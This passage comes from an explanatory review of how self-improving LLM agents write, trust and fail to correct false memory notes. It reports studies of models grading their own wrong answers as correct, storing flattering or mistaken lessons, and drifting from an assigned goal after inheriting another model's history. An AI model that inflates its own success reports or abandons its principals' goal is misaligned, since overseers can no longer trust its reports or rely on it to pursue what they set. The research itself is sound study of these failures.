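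Wang and colleagues then let the models keep adding guards over four rounds, with no way to remove any. The software accepted any addition that did not lower the score. The number of runs with the unnecessary guard rose from 1 of 60 after the first round to 11 of 60 after the fourth, even though the instructions no longer assumed a failure and each round's prompt reported a perfect score. The task itself seems to have created the pressure to add something. GLM-5.1 made the error less often than before, while a DeepSeek model that had never made it now made it in 5 of its 12 runs.

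The guard blocked no legal moves, so it had no effect on the score and the software did not reject it. When the software instead required the model to point to a real failure that each new guard would prevent, none of the 60 runs added the unnecessary guard, and all still added the necessary ones.

### Agents that grade their own work

In these experiments, the agent at least learned correctly whether it had succeeded. Outside a benchmark, there is often no answer key, so the agent or a similar model has to judge whether an answer is right. If that model accepts a wrong answer, the agent can store it as an example to follow.

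Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how often this happens. They had three models answer factual questions, grade their own answers without seeing the correct ones, and store the answers with their grades. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its wrong answers as correct, GPT-5.4 41%, and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. The researchers did not check the answers in the same way for every model, so the figures can't be used to rank the models.

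An obvious remedy is to have a stronger model check the grades. This works only if the checker doesn't make the same mistakes. Asadolahi and colleagues define the bias in each stored grade as $b_i = r_i - U_i$, where $r_i$ is the grade and $U_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A good checker's scores should correlate strongly with $U_i$, and its errors should not correlate with $b_i$. They tested several checkers on Haiku's answers:

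| Checker | Correlation of its scores with the truth | Correlation of its errors with Haiku's bias |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, acting as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Average of three GPT-5.4 models | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| A checker that looks up evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 |

GPT-5.4 tracked the truth slightly better than the smaller model did, but its errors overlapped with Haiku's about as much as the smaller model's did. Adding more judges didn't help either. When all three GPT-5.4 models agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Part of the overlap is an artefact of the formula, which subtracts the same $U_i$ from both scores, but the same formula applied to the checker that looked up evidence, and that checker did far better.

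Asadolahi and colleagues then tested a complete agent on 1,534 questions that required it to write database queries. For each question, the agent retrieved the four most similar past questions, along with the queries it had written for them and the grades it had given those queries. It graded leniently, passing 90% of its correct queries but also 76% of its wrong ones.

These figures allow an estimate of how many of the queries it trusted were wrong. If the agent gets a share $e$ of its queries wrong, passes a share $\ell$ of the wrong ones and a share $s$ of the correct ones, then the share of wrong queries among those it passes is

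$$q = \frac{e\ell}{e\ell + (1-e)s}$$

With no wrong queries in its memory, the agent would get about 32% of the questions wrong. Then $e\ell = 0.32 \times 0.76 = 0.24$ and $(1-e)s = 0.68 \times 0.90 = 0.61$, which makes $q$ about 28%. But the agent also made more mistakes when it retrieved wrong examples, and its error rate rose by about 0.38 points for each percentage point of wrong queries among the trusted ones. With that included, the formula settles at 45%, close to the 42% that Asadolahi and colleagues observed. This supports their account, although the inputs and the observed share come from runs of the same agent.

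Even so, memory didn't make the agent worse overall. It answered 52.4% of the questions correctly with no memory and 54.0% with self-graded memory. When a program marked down suspicious queries, such as those that crashed or returned nothing, accuracy rose to 56.9%. The last two figures average only two runs, in which correcting the grades added 1.9 and 3.9 points. Lenient grading seems to have prevented much of the improvement this agent could have gained from its memory.

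### Wrong lessons from correct grades

Accurate grades don't solve the problem either. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ReasoningBank and an older system, Agent Workflow Memory, which saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts only. Both systems originally relied on a model to judge whether an attempt had succeeded. The study gave them the benchmark's own grades instead, and used GPT-5-mini both to do the tasks and to write the notes.

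Their main test was WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on websites such as shops, maps and a code-hosting service. The agent completed 54.8% of them without memory and 56.3% with ReasoningBank, a gain that could be due to chance ($p = 0.23$). In these runs, the agent did the tasks in the usual order, which starts with easy ones. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 4.5 percentage points compared with no memory.

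A likely reason is that an agent that begins with easy tasks fills its memory with lessons from attempts that mostly worked. When the tasks are shuffled, it writes some of its first lessons about hard tasks it doesn't understand, then applies them to every later task. But wrong diagnoses of failures can't be the only problem, because Agent Workflow Memory never learns from failures and still did slightly worse than ReasoningBank on one of the shuffled orders, at 49.1% against 49.8%.

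The results also varied more from run to run when the agent had a memory. Across three identical runs of the code-hosting tasks, the gap between the best and worst was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Variation increased in 17 of the 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation, but one would expect an increase if a chance event early in a run led to a lesson that affected the rest of it.

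When Ye and colleagues read the lessons, they found many that sounded sensible but did not suit the task. The agent could only use a web browser, yet it kept advising itself to use APIs. It also advised itself to ask the user for confirmation, which the test environment didn't support, so it could end up waiting until time ran out.

In one case, a user of the shopping site asked for something to help with teeth grinding. The agent was supposed to find a mouth guard, but it recommended seeing a dentist. After learning that it had failed, it wrote a lesson about gathering details from patients before giving medical advice. The agent had indeed failed, but the lesson missed the reason, which was that it gave medical advice instead of looking for a product. In other cases, a bug in the benchmark caused it to reject a correct answer, and the agent invented a lesson to explain the failure.

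Some wrong lessons came from successes. When the map website was slow to load, the agent estimated distances with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance between two points on a globe. Roads are rarely that direct, but the estimate was sometimes close enough to pass, so the agent saved the method and used it again. The earlier the agent saved the method, the more often it came up in later tasks.

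This seems to conflict with Nakayashiki's finding that lucky successes did no measurable harm. The results may differ because Nakayashiki's models had a long log showing that the lucky tool was less reliable than the other one, while the agent on the map site had no record of how often its estimates were wrong.

Ye and colleagues tried to prevent these errors by showing the model, when it wrote its lessons, how the benchmark had scored the attempt and which clicks or entries had failed. They also told it not to recommend APIs or user confirmation. These changes raised the success rate from 49.8% to 52.7% on one shuffled order and by 1.1 points on the other. In both cases, the agent still did worse than with no memory.

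## Why agents neither check nor correct what they wrote

An agent can catch a false note when it reads the note before acting or when it reviews what it has written. Often, it acts on the note without checking it, and if it reviews the note, it approves it.

### What a note leaves out

A note such as "cleared Mt. Moon" doesn't show how sure the agent was, what it had seen, or what would prove the note wrong, so the agent can't tell a false note from a true one by reading it.

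A note also stays the same when what it describes changes. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (2026) calls such outdated notes "stale-but-confident" and gives the example of a note about which file contains a program's data loader. If a programmer moves the code, the note becomes false, but the agent can still retrieve it and will probably act on it as confidently as before. Conclusions go stale too. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) describes how an agent with accurate records can still publish something that no longer passes its checks, because the reasons for an earlier approval no longer hold and the agent isn't looking where the change happened.

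It would help agents to be able to tell what they perceived from what they imagined, which psychologists call reality monitoring. It is part of source monitoring, which means working out where a memory came from. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts a standard test of reality monitoring for six models. The model sees some word pairs in full and makes up the second word of others, and later has to say which words it made up. An agent reading its notes may have less information than a model in this test, because the turn in which it saw or guessed something is usually no longer in its context.

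### Choosing which notes to check

Each check takes a step, so an agent that rechecked every note would gain little from having notes. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) uses the example of a shipping address that a user supplied sixty days ago. Whether the agent should confirm the address depends on how serious a mistake would be, which the note doesn't record.

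Agents therefore have to choose which notes to check, and they can choose badly. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six one-line notes about a struggling business, each linked to an archived record. The model could look up two of the records before deciding what to do. According to one note, a targeted discount had brought some benefit but lost customers, and the business should not use it again. In half the runs, a newer record had withdrawn this ban, which the model could discover only by looking up the note's record. A competitor then cut its prices, which made the discount tempting.

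The six models were much less likely to check this note when it ruled something out. They looked it up in 20% of runs, compared with 67% when Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the ban with neutral text.

Where the ban had been withdrawn, the models still obeyed it in 116 of 150 runs (77%). A repeat with new wording and a second scenario about choosing a supplier both gave 75%. The decision depended almost entirely on whether the model had seen the newer record. In the first set of runs, models that had looked up the right note followed the newer record in 32 of 32 runs, while the others made the choice that fitted it in 2 of 118. When the software used one of the two checks on that note for them, decisions that fitted the newer record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150.

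A further experiment varied the number of checks:

| Checks allowed | Runs that checked the note with the ban | Expected from choosing at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

The models gave the note low priority but didn't avoid it altogether, plausibly because a ban rules out an option and the agent then focuses its checks on the options that remain. Earlier work by Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check the notes that support the plan they already have. But the experiments don't establish the cause, and the models varied a lot. Claude Sonnet 5 failed to check the note in 24% of the relevant runs in one experiment and 64% in a later one, for reasons Nakayashiki could not determine.

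Showing the date of the latest record beside each note made no measurable difference. Adding a sentence that told the model to prefer checking notes that state a limit on one of the options did help. With two checks, it raised the number of decisions that fitted the current record from 16 out of 150 to all 150. But the outdated note in this scenario was a limit on the most tempting option, so the instruction led the model almost directly to it. The same instruction might not help an agent whose outdated note said that something was finished or that a tool worked.

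All these notes were written for the experiment, and the one with the ban was true at first. The results show what can happen when a note goes out of date, but not how often this happens in practice. They probably also apply to notes that were false from the start, since the reader can't tell the difference.

In *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026), Nakayashiki tested what affects a single check. One note made a discount sound good, although its source record reported lost customers and banned reuse. The memory store also described two plans, and a short code indicated which one was active. Changing one character of that code shifted the rate at which the models checked the discount note by 78 percentage points.

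Nakayashiki also placed an instruction in the notes about what to verify first. When the instruction gave only the note's ID, Claude Opus 5 ignored it in all 40 runs. Opus 5 followed the instruction in all 40 runs when it instead described the note to check as one that could invalidate a direction the model was not planning to take. When the instruction gave both the description and the ID, Opus 5 followed it in only 2 of 40. The GPT-5.6 models followed the instruction whether it gave the ID or the description.

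The description beat the bare ID by 35 points on average across six models, but by only 7 points, an inconclusive difference, across nine others. Nakayashiki does not claim to know why. For developers, this means a reminder to check a note can work on one model and fail on another.

### Continuing in line with the context

The text already in the context can also make new mistakes more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a simple task. They gave the model a list of common words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total.

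If a model gets each step right with a constant probability $p$, and never corrects itself, it gets through $t$ steps without a mistake with probability $p^t$. The number of steps it can complete with probability $s$ is then about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model with 99% accuracy per step would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for Qwen3-32B, the best in the main test, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 steps. The models' accuracy per step dropped as they went along.

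To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a step as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so old errors could not lower the score just by being carried forward. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

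The effect also appeared in larger models. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but got worse as the share of errors in those answers grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training a model to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a long run of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

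Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, did much better. With thinking turned on, the Qwen3 models stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewards correct answers over likely continuations. Another is that they worked on each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers in their written reasoning. If the second reason is the main one, thinking may give less protection to an agent with a notes file, because the agent keeps notes in order to refer to them.

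Telling models to check themselves didn't solve the problem. When Sinha and colleagues had models re-verify the previous total at each turn, Gemma models improved at first but then filled their context sooner and collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but an agent can do this only if the task doesn't depend on anything older.

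Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something like self-conditioning played a part in 20% of the failures in GAIA, 48% in ALFWorld and 33% in WebShop. The figures are rough because the researchers had to judge from short descriptions of what went wrong. Their search also included agents that blamed the wrong cause for a failure, which can happen without self-conditioning. In the vending simulation, o3-mini's 1,300 messages in the wrong format fit self-conditioning more closely.

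Models can pick up a goal from the context in the same way. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximize profit, while stakeholders sent messages pressing them to invest in low-emission companies. An older model, GPT-4o-mini, gave in to the pressure. Newer models held to the goal for all 30 steps when they started from scratch, but several continued GPT-4o-mini's mistake when they took over from it partway with its history in their context.

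Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from the goal after taking over. The thinking versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to recognize the right goal but often didn't fully return to it. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it fully. In a harder version, where the goal changed partway and the older history was longer, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

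In some of these failures, the model put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones it had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions told the model to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. An agent with false notes can similarly stop adding to an error but leave the old entries in place.

A model's own history had this effect too. When the researchers changed the instructions partway through a run from pursuing profit to keeping emissions low, Qwen3-235B and the standard Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the thinking version of Sonnet usually switched.

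The effect was much weaker in a second setting, where models decided the order of patients in an emergency room. Most models recovered fully there after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The task was simpler and the choices were clearer, which may explain the difference. Both settings used full histories, so the results don't show how a model would respond to a short note containing only the wrong goal.

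*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) gives an example of a false belief that came from stored memory. Earlier math problems had led an agent to associate the word "Tuesday" with doubling. On a new problem, it identified 61 as the correct answer but doubled it anyway and answered 122. This is one selected case, but it shows that an agent can identify the right answer and still follow its memory.

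### Reviewing an answer without new evidence

An agent might do better if it reviewed its work in a separate step. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested the simplest way of doing this. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, then answered again. It did this either without outside help or with software that compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched.

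| Model and test | First answer correct | After two reviews without help | With the correct answer used to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

When the models reviewed their own answers without help, the answers got worse. GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer to a math problem, but when it changed one, it was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one. The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so its two-point drop on common-sense questions is only four answers.

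The last column makes the models look better than they are. The software never let them change a correct answer, so their scores could not fall, and on a multiple-choice test even random guessing would have raised them. Huang and colleagues point out that the original Reflexion experiments also relied on an outside signal of whether an answer was correct. An agent that reviews a note such as "no exit east" usually has no such signal.

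Models seem to have more trouble finding a mistake than fixing it. According to *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (2023), they can correct a faulty chain of reasoning once someone tells them where the error is. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) draws the same conclusion from later research. This is a serious weakness for notes, because an agent with hundreds of entries has to identify the faulty entry before it can correct it.

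*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares model revisions with human ones, offers an explanation. People normally revise a belief because they have met information that conflicts with it. Asking a model to check its answer gives it no such information, so it in effect generates another answer. Likewise, an agent that rereads its notes with nothing to compare them against has no more evidence than it had when it wrote them.

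Models also treat an error differently depending on whose it appears to be. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. The "blind spot" is

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

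A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in its success rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer in 80 of 100 cases when the error was the user's, and in 28 of the same 100 when it was its own, would have a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. These models failed to correct many of their own errors even though they had the knowledge to do so.

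Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training data, since the examples used to train chat models rarely show anyone correcting themselves partway through an answer, while those used to train reasoning models often do.

A harness usually gives an agent its notes as part of the prompt or as the result of a tool call, so the model may read them as someone else's text and be more critical of them than of its own reply. But an agent can't tell from the note "no exit east" whether there is a door, whereas Tsui's models could work out the right answer from the question. Even then, when errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected were presented as someone else's, the models caught only 4–11% of them.

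### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models often stop partway through a problem to look back over their work, but much of this checking changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems and found that once they had reached an answer, their further reflection mostly confirmed it. Training on examples with plenty of reflection improved the models, but mainly by making their first answer more accurate.

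Models also failed to correct their errors in other studies. In one test in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), the model QwQ corrected none of its wrong answers and changed three correct ones to wrong ones. Models often noticed that something was wrong but started again without working out why the first attempt had failed. *FoE* (2026) found that reasoning models reflected less often and less deeply in later solutions to a problem than in their first. They made fewer real corrections, and more often refused to correct an error or made a "fake correction".

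Reasoning models may get past old errors mainly by solving the problem again, and seldom by spotting what went wrong. That would reconcile this result with the finding that thinking cures self-conditioning. Solving again works for a sum, because the model has all the numbers in front of it. But to check whether it really crossed a cave, an agent has to go and look, or find a record of what happened.

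*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) reports that models got better at finding and fixing their errors after training on their own critiques and receiving rewards for useful reflection. The method needs problems with known answers to select the good critiques, and very small models gained little from it. It may also make models overcautious, so that they "correct" steps that were already right. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* reports that prompts asking for fuller reflection can also help.

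Most of this research is about math problems that a model solves in a single session. It provides little evidence about whether a reasoning model would question a note it wrote a week earlier. That might be harder because the reasoning behind the note is gone, or easier because the model is no longer defending it.

### Critics that make the same mistakes

Many developers add a second model, a critic, to check the agent's work. This helps less if the critic tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent writes 10 false notes and its critic catches 80% of false notes in general. If the critic's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, it will miss about two of the 10. If it tends to accept the same false claims as the agent, it might miss eight.

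*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes. The study took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer. The overlap was larger for models with the same developer or architecture, and for more accurate models. A developer who replaces a weak critic with a strong one may therefore get a better but less independent judge. These results fit Asadolahi and colleagues' finding that GPT-5.4 shared many of Claude's errors when it checked Claude's answers.

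Using several copies of one model doesn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate math problems over two rounds, producing nine answers per problem, and the copies got 83.0% right. A majority vote among nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

A fresh start does help with some kinds of error. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had a model review finished work in a new session that contained only the work, not the conversation that had produced it. This caught more errors than a second review in the original session, although the two reviews also differed in the language they used. The proposed explanation is that the old conversation leads the model to see the work as it did while writing it.

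An agent with a notes file often starts fresh sessions, but the notes carry its old beliefs into each one. A reviewer that sees only the notes can find contradictions and vague wording, but it can miss a false note that is clear and consistent with the rest. The critic in Claude's Pokémon run made this kind of mistake when it assured Claude that Mt. Moon was beaten.

A model from another developer may notice more errors, but when it does, it's hard to say why. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compares reviewers on documents with planted defects, and reports that its design can't separate the effect of a reviewer's independence from the effect of its ability.

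As in the locked-door example, notes that agree may all come from one mistake. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that such linked, unsupported beliefs can repeatedly pass simple checks and end up in memory. A filter that keeps only notes that fit the others may even remove the true ones once most are false.

### When models do retract a note

There is also good evidence that strong models will give up a false or outdated note once they see a newer record. In Nakayashiki's first experiment, they followed the newer record in 145 of 150 runs. In the later experiment, which varied the number of checks, they followed it in 95–97% of runs. The small model in Choi and colleagues' example of the empty pot behaved very differently.

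The comparison is not quite fair, because Nakayashiki's archive explicitly labeled which record was current. Evidence in a game or an office rarely has such a label.

Stronger models may also correct their notes more thoroughly. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two models that maintained the notes in a memory system. When a fact changed, the larger model, GLM-4.6, rewrote the note, while a smaller Qwen model marked it as updated but left the old wording. Another model then answered 81% of questions correctly from GLM's notes and 67% from Qwen's. GLM's advantage disappeared when the software merged notes about the same thing before the answering model read them. The score with GLM's notes stayed at 81%, while the score with Qwen's rose to 93%.

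Capable models can therefore change their minds when they encounter evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did so in AI Village, when it withdrew its claim about an adversary. Whether models look for evidence on their own is less certain. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the models that checked the outdated ban in only a fifth of runs, and Gemini tested its claim only after staff had asked the other agents to help it.

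### Ledgers and replications

People also write things down wrongly and trust them later, so some professions have developed routines for catching such errors. A bookkeeper, for example, compares a company's ledger with its bank statement. Rereading the ledger can reveal a sum that doesn't add up, but the bookkeeper needs the bank statement to find a payment that was recorded and never made, because the bank records payments independently.

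Scientific replication works similarly. A second team repeats an experiment and collects new data. If it only reread the first team's notebook, it might find a calculation error but would not learn that the original sample was contaminated.

In both routines, the person checking doesn't have to guess which entry is false, because the mismatch shows where to look. This avoids the difficulty models have in finding errors. Some agents have had a second source like this, such as the supplier's dated email in the vending simulation and the map the harness kept in Gemini's Pokémon game.

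The second source has to be independent, though. A bank statement can't confirm a company's ledger if someone at the company typed it up from that ledger. The file that seemed to confirm AI Village's 93-person mailing list had the same problem, since one of the agents had made it.

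## How acting on a false note produces more of them

An agent may act on a false note many times without checking it, and each action can reinforce the error. The agent may treat an old mistake as an example and copy it. It may avoid whatever the note warns against and never see the evidence that would prove the note wrong. Or it may follow a bad lesson, read the record of what it did, and write the same lesson again.

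### Copying earlier attempts

Suppose an agent answers questions about hospital records by writing database code. A doctor asks how many patients received aspirin, but the agent's code counts prescriptions, so a patient with three prescriptions is counted three times. The harness saves the question and the code. When someone asks about ibuprofen, the harness retrieves the aspirin example as the closest match, and the agent changes the name of the drug and reuses the rest. The harness saves this code too, so a question about codeine will bring up two examples with the same mistake.

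Here the agent's store contains an accurate record of what it did, not a false lesson. The harm comes when the agent treats that record as an example to follow.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this kind of copying in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer 2,392 questions about health records, another predicted the path a car should take in 2,000 traffic situations, and the third named the type of attack behind 1,200 samples of network traffic. Before each task, the harness found one to four similar past tasks and showed the agent what it had done in them.

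The more a retrieved task resembled the new one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following. For the health-records agent, they measured the resemblance with a program that detects plagiarized code. They also saw the pattern in the driving task with the larger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

This correlation doesn't prove that the agents were copying, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. For example, two cars in nearly the same position should take nearly the same path. A better test is to correct the examples and see whether the agent improves. Xiong and colleagues did this with the driving agent by replacing its stored paths with the true ones while keeping the retrieved situations the same. The agent improved immediately, and its lead over the ordinary version grew during the run when the harness stored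 either every attempt or every attempt that a language model approved.

Xiong and colleagues attribute the growing gap to error propagation, in which the agent follows a faulty example and the harness stores the faulty result as another example. That is plausible, but the gap could grow even if errors didn't lead to more errors. The store began with 180 correct examples, and as it filled with the agent's own attempts, the agent would have retrieved those original examples less often.

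In a further test, they added random errors to the starting examples and stopped the harness from storing anything new. The agent's performance fell quickly within 500 tasks. Since the store never changed, the result shows that bad examples do harm each time the agent uses them, but it doesn't show that they multiply.

What the harness chose to store made a large difference:

| What the harness stores | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
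|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that match the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |
| The same, minus records that led to poor results | 42.7% | 51.8% | 67.7% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new in two of the three tasks and made almost no difference in the third. Storing only the attempts a language model approved helped a great deal with health records, even though approval there meant only that the agent had signaled it was finished. In the driving task, the agent did worse with the same kind of filter than with only its starting examples.

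The last row adds a deletion rule. Once the agent has used a record five times, the harness averages the results of the tasks where it was used and deletes the record if the average is poor, so nobody has to work out what is wrong with it. Some of the deleted records had looked like good matches for a new task but led to quite different answers, so the improvement didn't come only from removing mistakes.

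The two best rows depend on having the right answers, which an agent at work usually doesn't. When a language model judged the results instead, the deletion rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%. An inaccurate judge can delete good examples as well as keep bad ones.

Correct examples aren't always the most useful either. Towards the end of the driving run, the agent that learned from its own best attempts overtook the version with the true paths. Its own nearly correct paths may have been easier for the model to follow.

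### Evidence the agent never collects

An agent copies a mistake by continuing to do something, but if it has noted that something doesn't work, it stops trying it and learns nothing more about it.

Suppose an agent tries each new method once and writes down the result as a rule. One method works 80% of the time and another works 20% of the time. The agent is equally likely to get a misleading first result from either, but what happens afterwards is very different:

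| | Method that works 80% of the time | Method that works 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading first result | Failure (20% of runs) | Success (20% of runs) |
| False note | "This never works." | "This works." |
| What the agent does next | Avoids the method | Uses the method again |
| Chance that the next three tasks produce nothing against the note | 100% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% |
| Share of all runs in which the false note is still uncontradicted | 20% | 0.16% |

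After three more tasks, one run in five still has a false note ruling out the good method. Only about one run in 600 has a false note that recommends the bad method and has not yet been contradicted by a failure.

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, even a cold one. The paper is about people and organizations, which can look averse to risk or change simply because they stopped trying things that went badly at first.

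An agent that keeps a disappointing method as a last resort, instead of dropping it, can still form a biased view of it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a bias remains whenever a bad start leads to fewer further trials. In the paper's example, a learner tries an option whose results vary around a true average of zero. After two tries, the learner tries it ten more times if the average so far is positive, but only once more if it is negative.

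If the first two results average +1, the ten later ones dilute them, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If the first two average −1, a single later result barely dilutes them, and the expected final average is −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, but the bad ones leave a stronger mark. In general, with $k$ first tries, $h$ more after a good start and $l$ more after a bad one, the expected final average is

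$$-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{k}{2\pi}}\left(\frac{1}{k+l}-\frac{1}{k+h}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the results. With $k=2$, $h=10$, $l=1$ and $\sigma=1$, this comes to −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero. The bias shrinks as the number of trials grows, and it is larger when results vary more.

Better statistics remove only part of the problem. When learners adjust correctly for the amount of evidence, their errors average out to zero. But Denrell proves that if the results and initial expectations both follow a bell curve, more than half of such learners still end up rating the option below the value they expected before trying it.

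Agents usually keep much cruder records than these learners do. Du's survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes the agent version of the effect, using the example of the agent that believes an API always returns errors. Du considers this the central risk of letting agents write their own lessons and expects the damage to grow the longer an agent runs, since one wrong conclusion could affect thousands of decisions over several weeks. The survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

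Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, explain why the usual kind of note makes recovery difficult. Suppose an agent's calls to an API keep timing out, and the evidence makes it 60% likely that the service is broken and 40% likely that it is temporarily limiting requests. Most memory systems store only the more likely explanation:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_h b(h)$$

Here $b(h)$ is the probability of each explanation $h$, and $\hat{h}$ is the one the agent writes in its notes. If the agent writes only "API X failed", the note omits the other explanation and its 40% probability. The agent can't recover that explanation from its notes, so it would need completely new evidence to consider it again.

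Liao and colleagues point out that replacing the note with "API X is operational" doesn't solve this, because the next temporary error would reverse it.

Repeated trials help only if the failures are independent. An agent that required three failures before ruling out the method that works 80% of the time would wrongly reject it in 0.8% of runs instead of 20%. But when a service is limiting requests, three quick retries will probably all fail for the same reason, and the agent will write the same false note, now based on three failures instead of one.

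*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of a false note. For 30 hours, 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 were each on a separate copy of a simulated island. Each island had blocks, a rock and a ring, and the agents had no assigned task. The harness cleared each agent's context every hour but kept its notes. One agent had recorded as a fact that the rock could not be placed. In the third hour, it came across this assumption, tried again at a greater height, and succeeded. It then built with the rock and discovered that hard impacts with the rock created extra blocks.

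The agent did fail the first time, but its note left out the conditions of the failure. It corrected the note because it happened to retry, though the note gave it no reason to.

Cloos and colleagues also tested directly whether notes affected what agents could do. Deleting the description of a useful technique made an agent worse at the task that needed it. In another case, an agent had acquired a false belief about placing blocks, and it did better at building a tower after the researchers deleted that belief. This result covers only one false belief in one agent. A similar test would have settled how much Gemini's notes contributed to its search for tea.

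A false note that recommends a method can also last if using the method doesn't reveal the mistake. Claude's plan of fainting in Mt. Moon appeared to work every time, and the straight-line estimates of road distance passed often enough for the agent to keep using them. The comparison of 20% with 0.16% therefore applies only where the agent can see that a method has failed and attributes the failure to the method.

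### Writing the same lesson again

Acting on a false lesson can lead to a similar one even if the agent never copies the original. Suppose a household agent has the lesson "Cups are kept in cabinets, so don't waste time on the countertops." It has to fetch a cup and finds one in the seventh cabinet it opens, although there was another on the countertop. The harness stores the record as a success. Later, a model reads this record without seeing the original lesson and writes, "To find a cup, open the cabinets one by one." Nothing in the record suggests checking the countertops, because the first lesson kept the agent from looking there.

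This is the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe. They write the chain as

$$s_{\text{parent}} \rightarrow e_j \rightarrow H \rightarrow s_{\text{candidate}}$$

The agent has the old lesson $s_{\text{parent}}$ in its context while it produces the trajectory $e_j$. The harness later includes that trajectory in a set of records $H$, and a model uses those records to write the new lesson $s_{\text{candidate}}$.

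Deleting the first lesson leaves what came from it in the store, both the record of the cabinet search and the second lesson, about opening cabinets one by one. A developer could delete the second lesson too, but would first have to know that it came from the first. That requires a log of which lessons were in the context when the agent produced each record. Even with both lessons deleted, a model could read the remaining record and write the lesson again.

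Three probabilities determine how often a bad lesson leads to another one in the store:

- $q$ is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include at least one that the agent produced with a bad lesson in its context.
- $\alpha$ is the chance that the new lesson is also bad, given such records.
- $\eta$ is the chance that the harness stores the new lesson, given that it is bad and came from such records.

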